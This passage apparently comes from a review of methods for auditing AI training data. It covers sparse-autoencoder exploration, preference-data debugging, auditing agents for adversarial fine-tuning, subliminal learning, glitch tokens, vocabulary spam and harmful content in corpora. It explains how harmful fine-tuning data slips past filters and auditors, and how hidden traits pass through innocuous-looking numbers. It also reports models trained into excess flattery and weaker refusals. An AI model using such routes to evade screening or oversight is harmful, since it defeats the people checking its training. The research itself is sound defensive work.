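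They then wrote new prompts to test what Tulu 3 had learned. It did output "I hope it is correct", especially when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes for programming problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model built on the same base, never did. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that the developers gave the model that generated the training data. It isn't clear whether the developers wanted Tulu 3 to learn it.

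Nobody planted this phrase for the experiment, and it would have been a strange thing to search for. A count of common phrases might also have found it, but wouldn't have linked it to particular kinds of prompt. That link matters because an attacker would need a similar one to make a model misbehave only in certain situations. But the phrase is harmless, and the data was written for post-training, so it was much tidier than the web.

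### Features that the provider had removed

The autoencoder had 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521. In a footnote, they suggest this is because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features" before releasing the autoencoder. Removing them is understandable in a public tool that people can use to change a model's behaviour, but it is a serious flaw for someone looking for hazards, because the missing 6% could include the concepts that matter most.

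If the feature for weapons is missing, a document about making a weapon might still activate features for chemistry and instructions, but it would look like a school experiment, and no unusual pairing would appear. So a clean result from this autoencoder is weak evidence that a corpus is safe. Someone who trains their own autoencoder can avoid this problem by keeping all the features.

Other gaps are harder to close. An autoencoder learns concepts that occur in its training text, here a million chatbot conversations. When Jiang and colleagues used features to retrieve documents with a given property, the results were better on text that resembled those conversations. A web corpus may contain kinds of text that the autoencoder has no feature for. Goodfire's API accepted at most 2,048 tokens, so the experiments used only short texts. The method also takes more compute than ordinary embeddings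 because a large model has to read every document.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach a model

Even if a concept is common in a dataset, a model may not learn anything from it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what a model would learn from its preference data, which developers use after pretraining to shape its behaviour. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen one. The researchers studied Dolci, the preference dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models. It has about 260,000 pairs of responses, or roughly one for every 1,400 documents in C4.

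In theory, preference training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If β is 1 and one response has a reward 0.7 higher than another, its probability relative to the other roughly doubles. The reward can be a sum of parts for separate concepts, such as accuracy and politeness, and each part multiplies the probability by its own factor. If the chosen responses happen to contain more emojis, emojis get a factor too, even though nobody meant to reward them.

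To find these accidental rewards, Bhalla and colleagues computed sparse autoencoder features for both responses in every pair. A single behaviour can be spread over many narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. They also grouped the pairs by the topic of the responses. For each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a concept occurred in chosen responses than in rejected ones, then subtracted the same difference for the rest of the data.

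Suppose one group consists of dangerous requests, and refusals make up 30% of the chosen responses and 70% of the rejected ones, a difference of −40 percentage points. If the difference is +5 points in the rest of the data, the score for refusals in this group is −45, and the prediction is that the model will refuse such requests less often. Bhalla and colleagues kept only results that had the same direction in both halves of the data. They also ran the analysis in reverse, grouping prompts and checking which concepts the chosen responses to each group contained.

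They checked the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and comparing its responses before and after. Across the whole dataset, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much different concepts changed (an R² of 0.9). For particular groups of prompts, R² was 0.58. These groups were often about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the result might be weaker for users who ask about other things.

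The analysis by groups of prompts turned up a very specific kind of fan fiction. Goodfire's own account of the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen response writes the scene in detail, and the rejected one politely declines. In the paper's experiments, preference training increased the model's tendency to write questionable fan fiction. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that made Dolci, confirms the finding and points out that nobody had to define the behaviour before the method revealed it.

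This is the clearest case of exploration finding training content that nobody would have searched for. It is weaker evidence about hazards, because the stories are more silly than dangerous. Reading random pairs might also have found them. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 random pairs would probably include at least one from a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, and a reader would be unlikely to miss a story about fish dying of a smell.

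Finding the stories was also easier than acting on the discovery. Bhalla and colleagues wrote search patterns to remove the stories from the preference data, but the model still became somewhat more likely to write them. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the data from an earlier stage of training.

The method also found a more serious problem in Dolci, which contains many pairs where the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. Some of the requests are framed as fiction or hypothetical questions. Tests confirmed that models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests after training on the data. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which is desirable. Developers already test for refusals, so the hazard was known, but it still appeared in a carefully built dataset. Changing the reward restored many of the refusals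 and kept most of the improvement in general ability.

Other finds included made-up links in answers about sensitive subjects and excessive praise for users who asked speculative physics questions. General tests of flattery had shown almost no change from preference training, and they missed the excessive praise because it was confined to one subject.

Goodfire also presents a planted-content test as proof that its method works. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins, then trained a model on the result. The model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Goodfire says its method identified the goblins and removed their effect, but according to the paper, the researchers built the goblin detector from separate examples with and without goblins. Because they already knew what they were looking for, the experiment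 shows only that they could suppress a known behaviour, and doesn't show that they could discover an unknown one. At 5%, the planted content would also have been easy to find by reading a few dozen responses at random.

Goodfire is marketing the method as part of a commercial platform, so it has an interest in showing that the method works. The accuracy of the predictions is still good evidence, since they could easily have been wrong. Another difficulty in applying the method to a pretraining corpus is that web pages don't come with rejected versions for comparison. Bhalla and colleagues found the larger group of fan fiction by adapting the method to data without such pairs, but they report accuracy figures only for preference data.

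### Agents that audit a dataset

A language model can also investigate a dataset by itself. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) applies this approach to fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model further on their own data. A malicious customer can use such a service to remove the model's safeguards. The paper's auditing agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had to rate each job's risk from 0 to 10 before the new model went into use.

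The auditor could open individual training examples, question the model from before and after fine-tuning, run a set of 330 harmful requests on it, and write small programs. It could also ask for a summary of the entire dataset, for which other copies of a language model summarised the data in chunks and another combined the results. The instructions described dangerous behaviour in general terms and didn't mention particular attacks. In this respect, the experiment is a better test of discovery than the goblin experiment, though the auditor still knew it was looking for a model that would do harm.

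Egler and colleagues used eight harmful fine-tuning jobs based on published research and five harmless ones. No single example in the harmful datasets would have alerted a content filter. They audited each job 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, the auditor detected the harmful jobs in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and wrongly flagged a harmless job in one of 100 (1%).

An auditor that could only open examples and question the models detected 20.3% of harmful cases at the same false alarm rate, and adding summaries raised this to 43.7%. Summaries were especially useful when only 1% of a dataset was harmful, because an auditor that opens a few examples is likely to miss all the harmful ones. Summaries gave Clio the same advantage on chat logs, but here the researchers knew the right answers and could measure it.

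The exact percentages are unreliable because, with 100 harmless audits, a 1% false alarm rate depends on a single audit. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, detection with all the tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, but detection with examples, questions and summaries fell only to 41.9%. Using several auditors made the results more reliable. When one auditor reviewed the reports of ten others, it detected 49.4% of harmful cases without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

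Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, though its answers weren't very useful. A dataset of insecure code meant for teaching could also help someone who wanted to exploit it. As Egler and colleagues acknowledge, a good enough auditor can get a harmless model to misbehave, so it isn't always clear what should count as an error.

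Even a 1% false alarm rate is high when harmful data is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful, the auditor would catch 56 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so about one in 19 alarms would be real.

The chunk-by-chunk approach would also become less reliable on a pretraining corpus. If each summary covered 100 items, reducing C4 to something a person could read would take three rounds of summarising, and a single strange document would be missed if any round left it out. The auditor also relied on questioning a trained model, which doesn't exist yet when developers are deciding what to put in a pretraining corpus.

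### Data whose effect is not visible in its text

The jobs that the auditor caught least often used sequences of numbers that looked completely innocent. They relied on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output, even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. When the auditor did flag these numbers, it often did so because the wording of the prompts made it suspect a different kind of attack.

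*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune the student on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

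A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher model has two adjustable numbers, a and b, which both start at 1. Its preference for cats is a, and its output on number sequences is a + b. Training it to prefer cats more strongly raises a to 2, so its output on number sequences rises from 2 to 3. A student that also starts with a = b = 1 is then trained to output 3 on number sequences. Because a and b affect the output equally, training changes them equally, and both rise to 1.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's extra preference for cats from data that never mentions animals. In a student with a different internal structure, a might not affect the output on number sequences, in which case this training wouldn't change its preference for cats.

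Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different ones. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) still lists a shared base model as a condition, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share the internal structures that link a bias to its effect on the output. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo found exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They trained thousands of small students and compared them with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Some students acquired the preference even when they differed from the teacher in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture.

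The effect was usually much weaker in those cases. In Pythia, a family of small open models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did. The median increase in these students' probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 0.8 points, so the effect doesn't strictly require a shared origin.

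Subliminal learning also depends on details of the training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all of a small model, so it isn't limited to LoRA. The instructions a student sees also matter. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the opening instructions matched those used in training and in 12.9% when there were none, compared with 8.9% before training.

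It is unclear how much this matters for pretraining. These experiments fine-tuned students on thousands of outputs from one teacher, while a web corpus mixes text from many models with human writing. Tang and colleagues also tested Pythia models from different points in pretraining and found that the effect was weak at first and then rose sharply, so a model early in its pretraining may be less susceptible. But developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and a teacher's bad traits could pass to the student in the same way as a preference for cats.

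Reading the dataset doesn't help someone exploring it, because the numbers have no harmful meaning. Neither a topic label nor a list of concepts would reveal the preference. Counting can sometimes detect the signal. Tang and colleagues measured how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made up new sequences with the same frequencies but no other pattern. These sequences transmitted between 40% and 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. An analyst who compared a biased teacher's numbers with an unbiased teacher's could therefore notice that some were too common. But they couldn't tell from the counts that the cause was a fondness for cats, or that it was worth investigating.

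Studies from 2026 found that harmful training data can pass screening, in which case examining the model after training may be more useful. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* uses the changes in a student model's weights to identify the trait it acquired, without access to the training data.

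## What a model's vocabulary reveals about its training data

Many companies keep their pretraining corpora secret but publish their models' vocabularies. A vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens into which a model divides text. A program called a tokenizer builds the list by counting which strings of characters are common in a large sample. Outsiders can therefore explore text they can't access by reading the list.

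### How a tokenizer builds its vocabulary

The usual method is byte-pair encoding. The tokenizer splits the sample into words and each word into bytes, the units computers use to store characters. It counts how often each adjacent pair occurs, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want.

Suppose the sample is "bet bet bet net net tent". The pair "e" and "t" occurs five times, more than any other, so "et" becomes the first new token. The most frequent pair is then "b" and "et", which occurs three times and becomes "bet". The pair "n" and "et" occurs twice and becomes "net". After these three merges, the vocabulary consists of the four single letters followed by "et", "bet" and "net". Someone who saw only this list could tell that the sample contained a lot of "bet", and probably more of it than "net". They could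 not tell that it contained "tent", because each pair in that word occurs only once.

The tokenizer numbers tokens in the order it merges them, so tokens with low numbers are usually common strings. English tokens are rarely longer than a word because the tokenizer splits text at spaces before merging. Chinese has no spaces between words, so an entire advertising slogan can become one token.

The method also leaves tokens in the vocabulary that no longer occur by themselves in the sample, such as "et" once "bet" and "net" exist. More seriously, developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, typically on a smaller dataset, and that dataset may differ from the model's training data.

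### How glitch tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, describe finding a set of odd tokens by accident while working on a way to find prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. They had used k-means to cluster the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, two open models with the same basic vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When they looked up the tokens nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same strings kept appearing, whatever the cluster was about, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "externalToEVA". These were the tokens nearest to the centre of the whole vocabulary in GPT-J and the smallest GPT-2, but they tended to be the farthest from it in the largest GPT-2.

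The two researchers then asked chatbots about the strings, which people now call glitch tokens, and got bizarre answers. Asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", a version of GPT-3 replied "distribute". The researchers eventually found 374 candidates and considered 133 of them "truly weird". GPT-J could repeat only 17 of 85 such tokens, although it repeated all 100 nonsense strings in a comparison test.

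Readers helped trace the strings. "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan" were the usernames of members of a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. Its most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. "externalToEVA" came from add-ons for a space flight game.

The forum post *Glitch Token Catalog* looked up many more glitch tokens in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and counted how many of its 20,610 files contained each one. "EStreamFrame", a piece of code from a gaming platform, did not appear in any of them. Other tokens are runs of garbled accented letters, with lengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, because the tokenizer repeatedly merged a run with its own copy. The long runs came from a few old archive.org comments that contained more than 600,000 of these letters.

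The accepted explanation is that such strings were frequent in the tokenizer's sample but almost absent from the training text, perhaps because someone had filtered out comments that were only numbers. A model learns what a token means from the text it appears in. If the token hardly ever appears, its embedding stays close to meaningless, and the model can respond strangely when a user types the string. But rarity may not explain every case. The token ".[" can also cause glitches, yet *Glitch Token Catalog* found it in 20,604 of the 20,610 files. The paper attributes this to models also learning to ignore tokens that don't help predict what comes next.

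This is one of the better examples of exploration revealing a new kind of problem. Few people would have thought to check whether the username of someone who posts counting numbers on Reddit could make a chatbot give confused answers.

### An automatic test for neglected tokens

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) turned the accident into a test that works on any model with public weights. For most of the models studied, the test relies on weight decay, a common training technique that repeatedly shrinks a model's weights slightly. Training on text that contains a token counteracts the shrinking of its embedding, but the embedding of a token that never occurs drifts towards zero. The test therefore lists the tokens with the smallest embeddings. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, it instead looks for embeddings that point in the same direction as those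 of known unused tokens.

The program then tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that would make the model repeat an ordinary token. It confirms a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

The test is accurate where researchers can check it. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the embeddings closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data, from the rarest tokens to the most common. Testing only the top 2% caught more than nine in ten of the tokens that a check of the entire vocabulary would have confirmed. In most models, Land and Bartolo confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. They warn that users could exploit such tokens to bypass a model's safeguards.

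Their results also support the accepted explanation. GPT-NeoX and OLMo share a tokenizer built on The Pile. GPT-NeoX, which also trained on The Pile, had 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo, which trained on other text, had 178. "SolidGoldMagikarp" passed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The models in each pair have the same vocabulary, so the differences most likely come from their training text.

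A single repetitive document can add tokens to a model's vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, published the tokenizer's data, so Land and Bartolo could trace individual tokens to their origin. Several words for Swiss German dialects came from one file, a list of solutions for a word game. Strange tokens can therefore be useful to someone exploring a corpus, but they don't prove that strange text was widespread.

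### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

People had already begun to use vocabularies to infer what was in the sample of text they were built from. In September 2023, suchenzang (2023) posted some of the long Chinese tokens from Baichuan, a Chinese model. They included "wear mask", "nucleic acid amplification testing" and "General Secretary Xi Jinping", which suggests that the sample contained a lot of official news from the pandemic.

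OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 with a new vocabulary designed to handle non-English languages better. Within days, researchers had sorted its Chinese tokens by length. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes a report in MIT Technology Review that more than 90 of the 100 longest came from spam websites. One translates as "Beijing race car betting", and others advertise lotteries or free pornography. "People's Republic of China" was among the few exceptions. Finding the spam required neither access to OpenAI's corpus nor a search phrase.

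The figure was also easy to misinterpret. The Language Log post took it to mean that such phrases made up 90% of the model's training text. Sorting tokens by length favours spam because, as one commenter pointed out, spammers often repeat long phrases. The same commenter found that the longest Korean tokens were mostly ordinary verb forms and transliterated English words.

### Counting the polluted tokens

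*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a polluted token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. It sorts these tokens into five categories: adult content, online gambling, unofficial online games, online video, and anomalous phrases such as "leave something for the master".

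Many polluted tokens look harmless. "Green grass" is the name of a well-known pornographic app, and the name of a gambling site in the Philippines can be read as an application for a doctorate there. Twelve native speakers therefore used Google to help label the GPT-4o tokens. When unsure, they labeled a token as adult content or gambling if at least three of the first five search results fell into that category.

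Other models have up to tens of thousands of Chinese tokens, too many for people to label, so Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Chinese language model on the human labels and gave it the top ten search results for each token. The table shows how many polluted tokens they found among those with at least three Chinese characters.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of tokens with three or more characters |
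|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.8% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for GPT, "more than 23%" of long tokens. That matches the paper's counts only if two-character tokens are included, which makes 912 of 3,920 polluted. Either way, OpenAI's newer vocabulary is far worse than the others. The true gap is probably even wider, because the detector wrongly flagged some harmless tokens in the other vocabularies, such as a recipe phrase about heating vegetable oil in a pan in GLM-4's and "play game" in DeepSeek's.

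### From token numbers to amounts of text

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam the text contained. Common strings tend to get low ID numbers, so the number gives a rough idea of frequency. To measure the relationship, they built tokenizers on four open corpora, including C4 and The Pile, counted how often each token occurred, and fitted a curve of the form

frequency = c × ID^(−k)

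If k were 1, a token with ID 100,000 would be half as common as one with ID 50,000. Actual token frequencies vary widely around the curve, so the researchers also fitted upper and lower limits.

In a test on the Chinese part of mC4, a multilingual web corpus, the method gave a vocabulary-based estimate that 3.13% of the text was polluted, compared with 2.14% by counting. The estimate was reasonable for the total, but estimates for separate categories were less reliable.

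The researchers then applied the method to GPT-4o, using a token that is the name of a Japanese adult-film performer. From the token's ID, 185,946, they estimated that the name makes up 0.000085% of the training text. On web pages that mention the performer, the name is only about one part in 5,900 of the text, so such pages would make up about 0.5% of the training text. To test this, they mixed such pages into The Pile at 0.5% and built a new tokenizer. The name got the ID 181,497, close to its ID in GPT-4o, and three fragments of the name also got IDs close to their GPT-4o ones. Other proportions gave clearly different results.

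The match is impressive, but it is unclear what the 0.5% is a share of. The formula divides by the amount of Chinese text, and the result is given as a share of GPT-4o's Chinese data in the introduction but as a share of the training data in the abstract. The test used 0.5% of a mostly English corpus. If only a small part of OpenAI's text was Chinese, 0.5% of that part is far less than 0.5% of the whole.

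The paper's claim that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common word for "hello" also looks mistaken. The two tokens have nearly the same ID, 185,946 and 188,633, so their frequencies on the fitted curve should be within a few percent of each other. The factor of 2.6 seems to compare amounts of text, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two. Zhang and colleagues call their estimate speculation, and only OpenAI could check it.

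### Whether the models learned from the spam

All of this describes the text sample used to build the tokenizer. OpenAI may have removed the spam before training the model, in which case the vocabulary reflects what the company collected but is little evidence of what the model learned. A commenter on Language Log made this objection in 2024, and glitch tokens prove that the tokenizer's sample and the model's training data can differ.

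The objection also applies to clean vocabularies. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek built its tokenizer on 24 gigabytes of text, a tiny amount compared with a modern pretraining corpus. Choosing that text carefully would keep spam out of the vocabulary even if the pretraining corpus were full of it.

GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that many of the spam phrases were rare in its training data. It could explain 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones, and repeat 54.2%, compared with 96.0%. GPT-4 Turbo, which has the older, clean vocabulary and splits the same phrases into smaller pieces, explained 72.2% and repeated all of them. If GPT-4o had trained on spam in the proportions its vocabulary implies, it should have handled these tokens well.

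Another explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the phrases appeared in the pretraining data but not in the later stages of training. They point out that GPT-4o often responds to one polluted token with another, as if the two had appeared together in its training data. They also found a page from a news website in mC4 that is mostly normal but has spam at the top and bottom, with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times. A filter that evaluates whole pages might well let it through.

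Better evidence comes from gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI confirms in its documentation that the models use an extended version of GPT-4o's vocabulary. It also says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, and especially for dangerous biological knowledge. That filtering would not necessarily remove gambling advertisements.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the size of every token's embedding. About 936 were tiny, which suggests the model never saw those tokens in training. These were reserved tokens and stray bytes, and included none of the Chinese spam. Several spam phrases had some of the largest embeddings among non-English tokens. A reader objected that too many things affect an embedding's size for this to be conclusive.

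Finke asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens. The models recognised some, including a phrase for watching free pornography, and failed on many others. Claude 4, the control, got all of them right. The OpenAI models tended to do better on phrases with more search results on GitHub, the code-sharing site (a correlation of 0.45). Some of those results are spam, but others are lists of phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learned a spam phrase from a blocklist.

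OpenAI most likely collected a lot of Chinese spam, removed most of it before training, and missed some. The vocabulary is strong evidence that the company collected the spam, but finding out what the model learned requires testing the model. These studies cover models released up to 2025, so it is unclear whether the newest vocabularies are cleaner.

### Which kinds of text leave a token behind

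A string has to be very frequent to get its own token. If Zhang and colleagues' estimate is right, the performer's name occurs about once in every 6 million Chinese characters, and it barely made it into a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. At that rate, a sample of 100 billion characters would contain the name about 17,000 times. A phrase that appears once in each of 250 planted documents would fall far short of that count, but it would come close if each document repeated it 67 times, as the news page did.

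Fluent text that varies its wording adds no distinctive tokens to a vocabulary, however much of it there is. A thousand different articles giving the same dangerous advice would mostly raise the counts of common words. A vocabulary is therefore good at exposing the same sort of text that counts of duplicates and frequent phrases catch, but it can be used even when the corpus is not public.

A model's vocabulary can also supply search terms that an outsider wouldn't think of. An English-speaking developer who wanted to remove Chinese pornography would be unlikely to search for "green grass". But someone still has to recognise what the token means, and Zhang and colleagues say they couldn't extend their study to other languages without a larger panel of experts. Finke lists odd tokens in Abkhaz, Armenian, Gujarati and Thai, which few AI researchers can read.

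This source of evidence may also disappear. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to the counts used to build a vocabulary, and Finke advises companies to leave uncommon strings out of their vocabularies. Both changes would make models more reliable, but outsiders would learn less about the training text.

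## Whether exploration finds hazards that targeted search misses

Researchers found the most clearly dangerous content reported in open training corpora by searching for it specifically: images of child sexual abuse, billions of phone numbers, and millions of pages that repeat Chinese state media. Exploration is worth the extra effort only if it also finds hazards that targeted searches would miss.

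### Personal data, test questions and toxic language

Elazar and colleagues searched ten corpora for personal data with regular expressions, which describe the shape of a string instead of its exact characters. Their pattern for phone numbers matches three digits, three more, then four, with optional punctuation in between. A further rule discards a match if "ISBN" or "DOI" appears within 50 characters, because book and article codes look similar to phone numbers.

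They then read up to 100 matches of each type in each corpus to estimate precision, the share of matches that really are phone numbers or addresses. Multiplying the number of matches by the precision gives an estimate of how many are real. In mC4-en, the phone pattern matched 6.16 billion strings and 66% of the sample were phone numbers, so the estimate is about 4.07 billion. Because the sample had only 100 matches, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.6 billion. The table gives the estimates for four corpora, with precision in brackets.

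| Corpus | Email addresses | Phone numbers | IP addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 7.6 million (99%) | 19.7 million (92%) | 0.8 million (56%) |
| mC4-en | 201 million (92%) | 4,068 million (66%) | 98 million (44%) |
| RedPajama | 35 million (100%) | 70 million (94%) | 1.1 million (30%) |
| The Stack | 4.3 million (53%) | 45 million (9%) | 4.5 million (55%) |

The pattern for IP addresses was right at most 56% of the time, partly because software versions such as 10.0.0.163 have the same format. In the source code of The Stack, ten of every eleven strings flagged as phone numbers were some other number.

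These figures don't show how much the patterns missed. Elazar and colleagues didn't estimate this, which they say is hard to do. A French phone number, usually written as five pairs of digits, would not match the phone number pattern. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study also couldn't see what their searches missed.

A targeted search for benchmark questions can work from a list of the questions. Elazar and colleagues took 82 test sets whose questions have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences, and checked whether all the parts of a question occurred in a single document. In 15 of the 82, at least 5% of the questions turned up in one or more of four corpora. Three pairs of test sets among the 15 appear to be the same questions under two names, because their figures are identical in all four corpora.

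RedPajama contained all 500 questions of COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, while the other three corpora contained about 1% of them. This suggests that RedPajama included a copy of the whole test. Xu and colleagues later found a substantial number of questions from 12 of 24 benchmarks in newer corpora, usually with the correct answers. A model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

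Toxic language is harder to specify. A word list flagged 0.01% of the documents in C4, or about 36,000, while a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter flagged 5.75%, or about 21 million. C4's builders had already removed documents with banned words, so a second word list was bound to find little. The classifier can flag hostile sentences that contain no banned words.

The classifier's figure is probably too high, at least for long documents, because a document counts as toxic if the classifier flags any sentence in it. If it wrongly flags one sentence in 1,000, it will flag 1% of harmless ten-sentence pages but 18% of harmless papers with 200 sentences. The word list also overcounts long documents. Of the ten corpora, its highest figure was 17%, for the academic papers in peS2o, which are unlikely to be the most abusive texts.

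### Abuse images in LAION-5B

Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5.8 billion captioned images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reports many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. Thiel mainly compared digital fingerprints of the dataset's images with lists that child protection organisations maintain. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material and reported the matches to child protection bodies in the United States and Canada. LAION, the nonprofit that published the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023.

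This is the most serious find in an open training dataset, and exploration would very probably have missed it. Even if the dataset contained 1,000 such images, only one in 5.8 million would be of this kind, and a random sample would need about 17 million images to have a 95% chance of including one. Looking at such images is also illegal in many countries, so browsing a dataset for them is not an option. Thiel's search did go somewhat beyond the lists, also using similarity searches and classifiers to find new candidates, many of which outside parties confirmed.

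### State media in a Chinese web corpus

In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues tested the hypothesis that governments that control their media also shape what language models learn, even without intending to. Their main case was China, and their corpus was CulturaX, an open collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents.

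The researchers needed examples of state media to search with. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* reports that they used 530,694 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. The paper's companion site, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains that they split every document into runs of five words and compared it with the articles by cosine similarity. A document counted as a match if its similarity to either set of articles was at least 0.2.

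Suppose a web page has a different five-word runs, an article has b, and they share s. If no run repeats, their similarity is

s / √(a × b)

Two texts with 100 runs each reach the 0.2 threshold if they share 20 runs. A page that copies an entire article reaches it even if the page is 25 times as long. The threshold therefore catches reposts within long pages, but it may also catch an independent report that quotes officials at length.

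The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the corpus. Among documents that mention plenary meetings of the Communist Party, the share rose to 24%. The researchers compare the 1.64% with the share from Chinese Wikipedia, which is 41 times smaller. This exaggerates the difference, because they counted copies of state media on any website but counted Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site.

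Waight and colleagues also tested whether such text affects a model's answers. They trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, on 6,400 additional state media documents. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, it then gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers urge caution about this result because recently added text influences a model more. They have no evidence that any government was trying to influence the models.

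A larger search suggests the problem is worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles and finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data.

### The argument for exploration and its weak points

The argument for exploring a corpus assumes that targeted search finds only what someone has specified, that exploration doesn't depend on such a specification, that unknown hazards produce visible signs in a summary of the corpus, and that somebody will recognise those signs.

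Targeted search generally finds only what someone has specified, but a specification can be very broad. The toxicity classifier flagged text that no word list described. The concern scores that Tamkin and colleagues used with Clio and the general instructions that Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent were broader still. Anyone can now ask a model whether a document contains anything concerning, without naming a danger. If such a detector were reliable, there would be little left for exploration to find.

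However, a detector that reads one document at a time can't detect a pattern that spans many. An article from a Chinese state newspaper looks like ordinary news, and stands out only because its phrases recur on so many other pages. Similarly, Clio exposed spam accounts even though none of their individual conversations broke a rule. A broad detector would also raise many false alarms. If C4 contained 250 harmful documents and the detector flagged all of them along with 1% of the harmless ones, only about one flag in 14,600 would be correct.

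Exploration still depends on some specification, because an analyst has to choose which features to measure and where to look. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Clio to watch for harms that it had not anticipated. A model first selected conversations about US politics and voting, and Clio then clustered them. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned. Somebody had to suspect that elections were a risk before this exploration could begin. But that suspicion takes far less foresight than writing a query for a particular harm, so exploration needs a less detailed specification than targeted search does.

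The premise that hazards leave a visible mark has the most evidence against it. When Elazar and colleagues explored LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, they counted duplicate captions, sources and lengths, and looked at the images behind the 25 most duplicated web addresses. Nothing they reported pointed to abuse images, although some of the ones Thiel found were probably in the English part. They were studying captions, so this is hardly a failure, but it shows that exploration can find many curiosities in a corpus and still miss its worst content.

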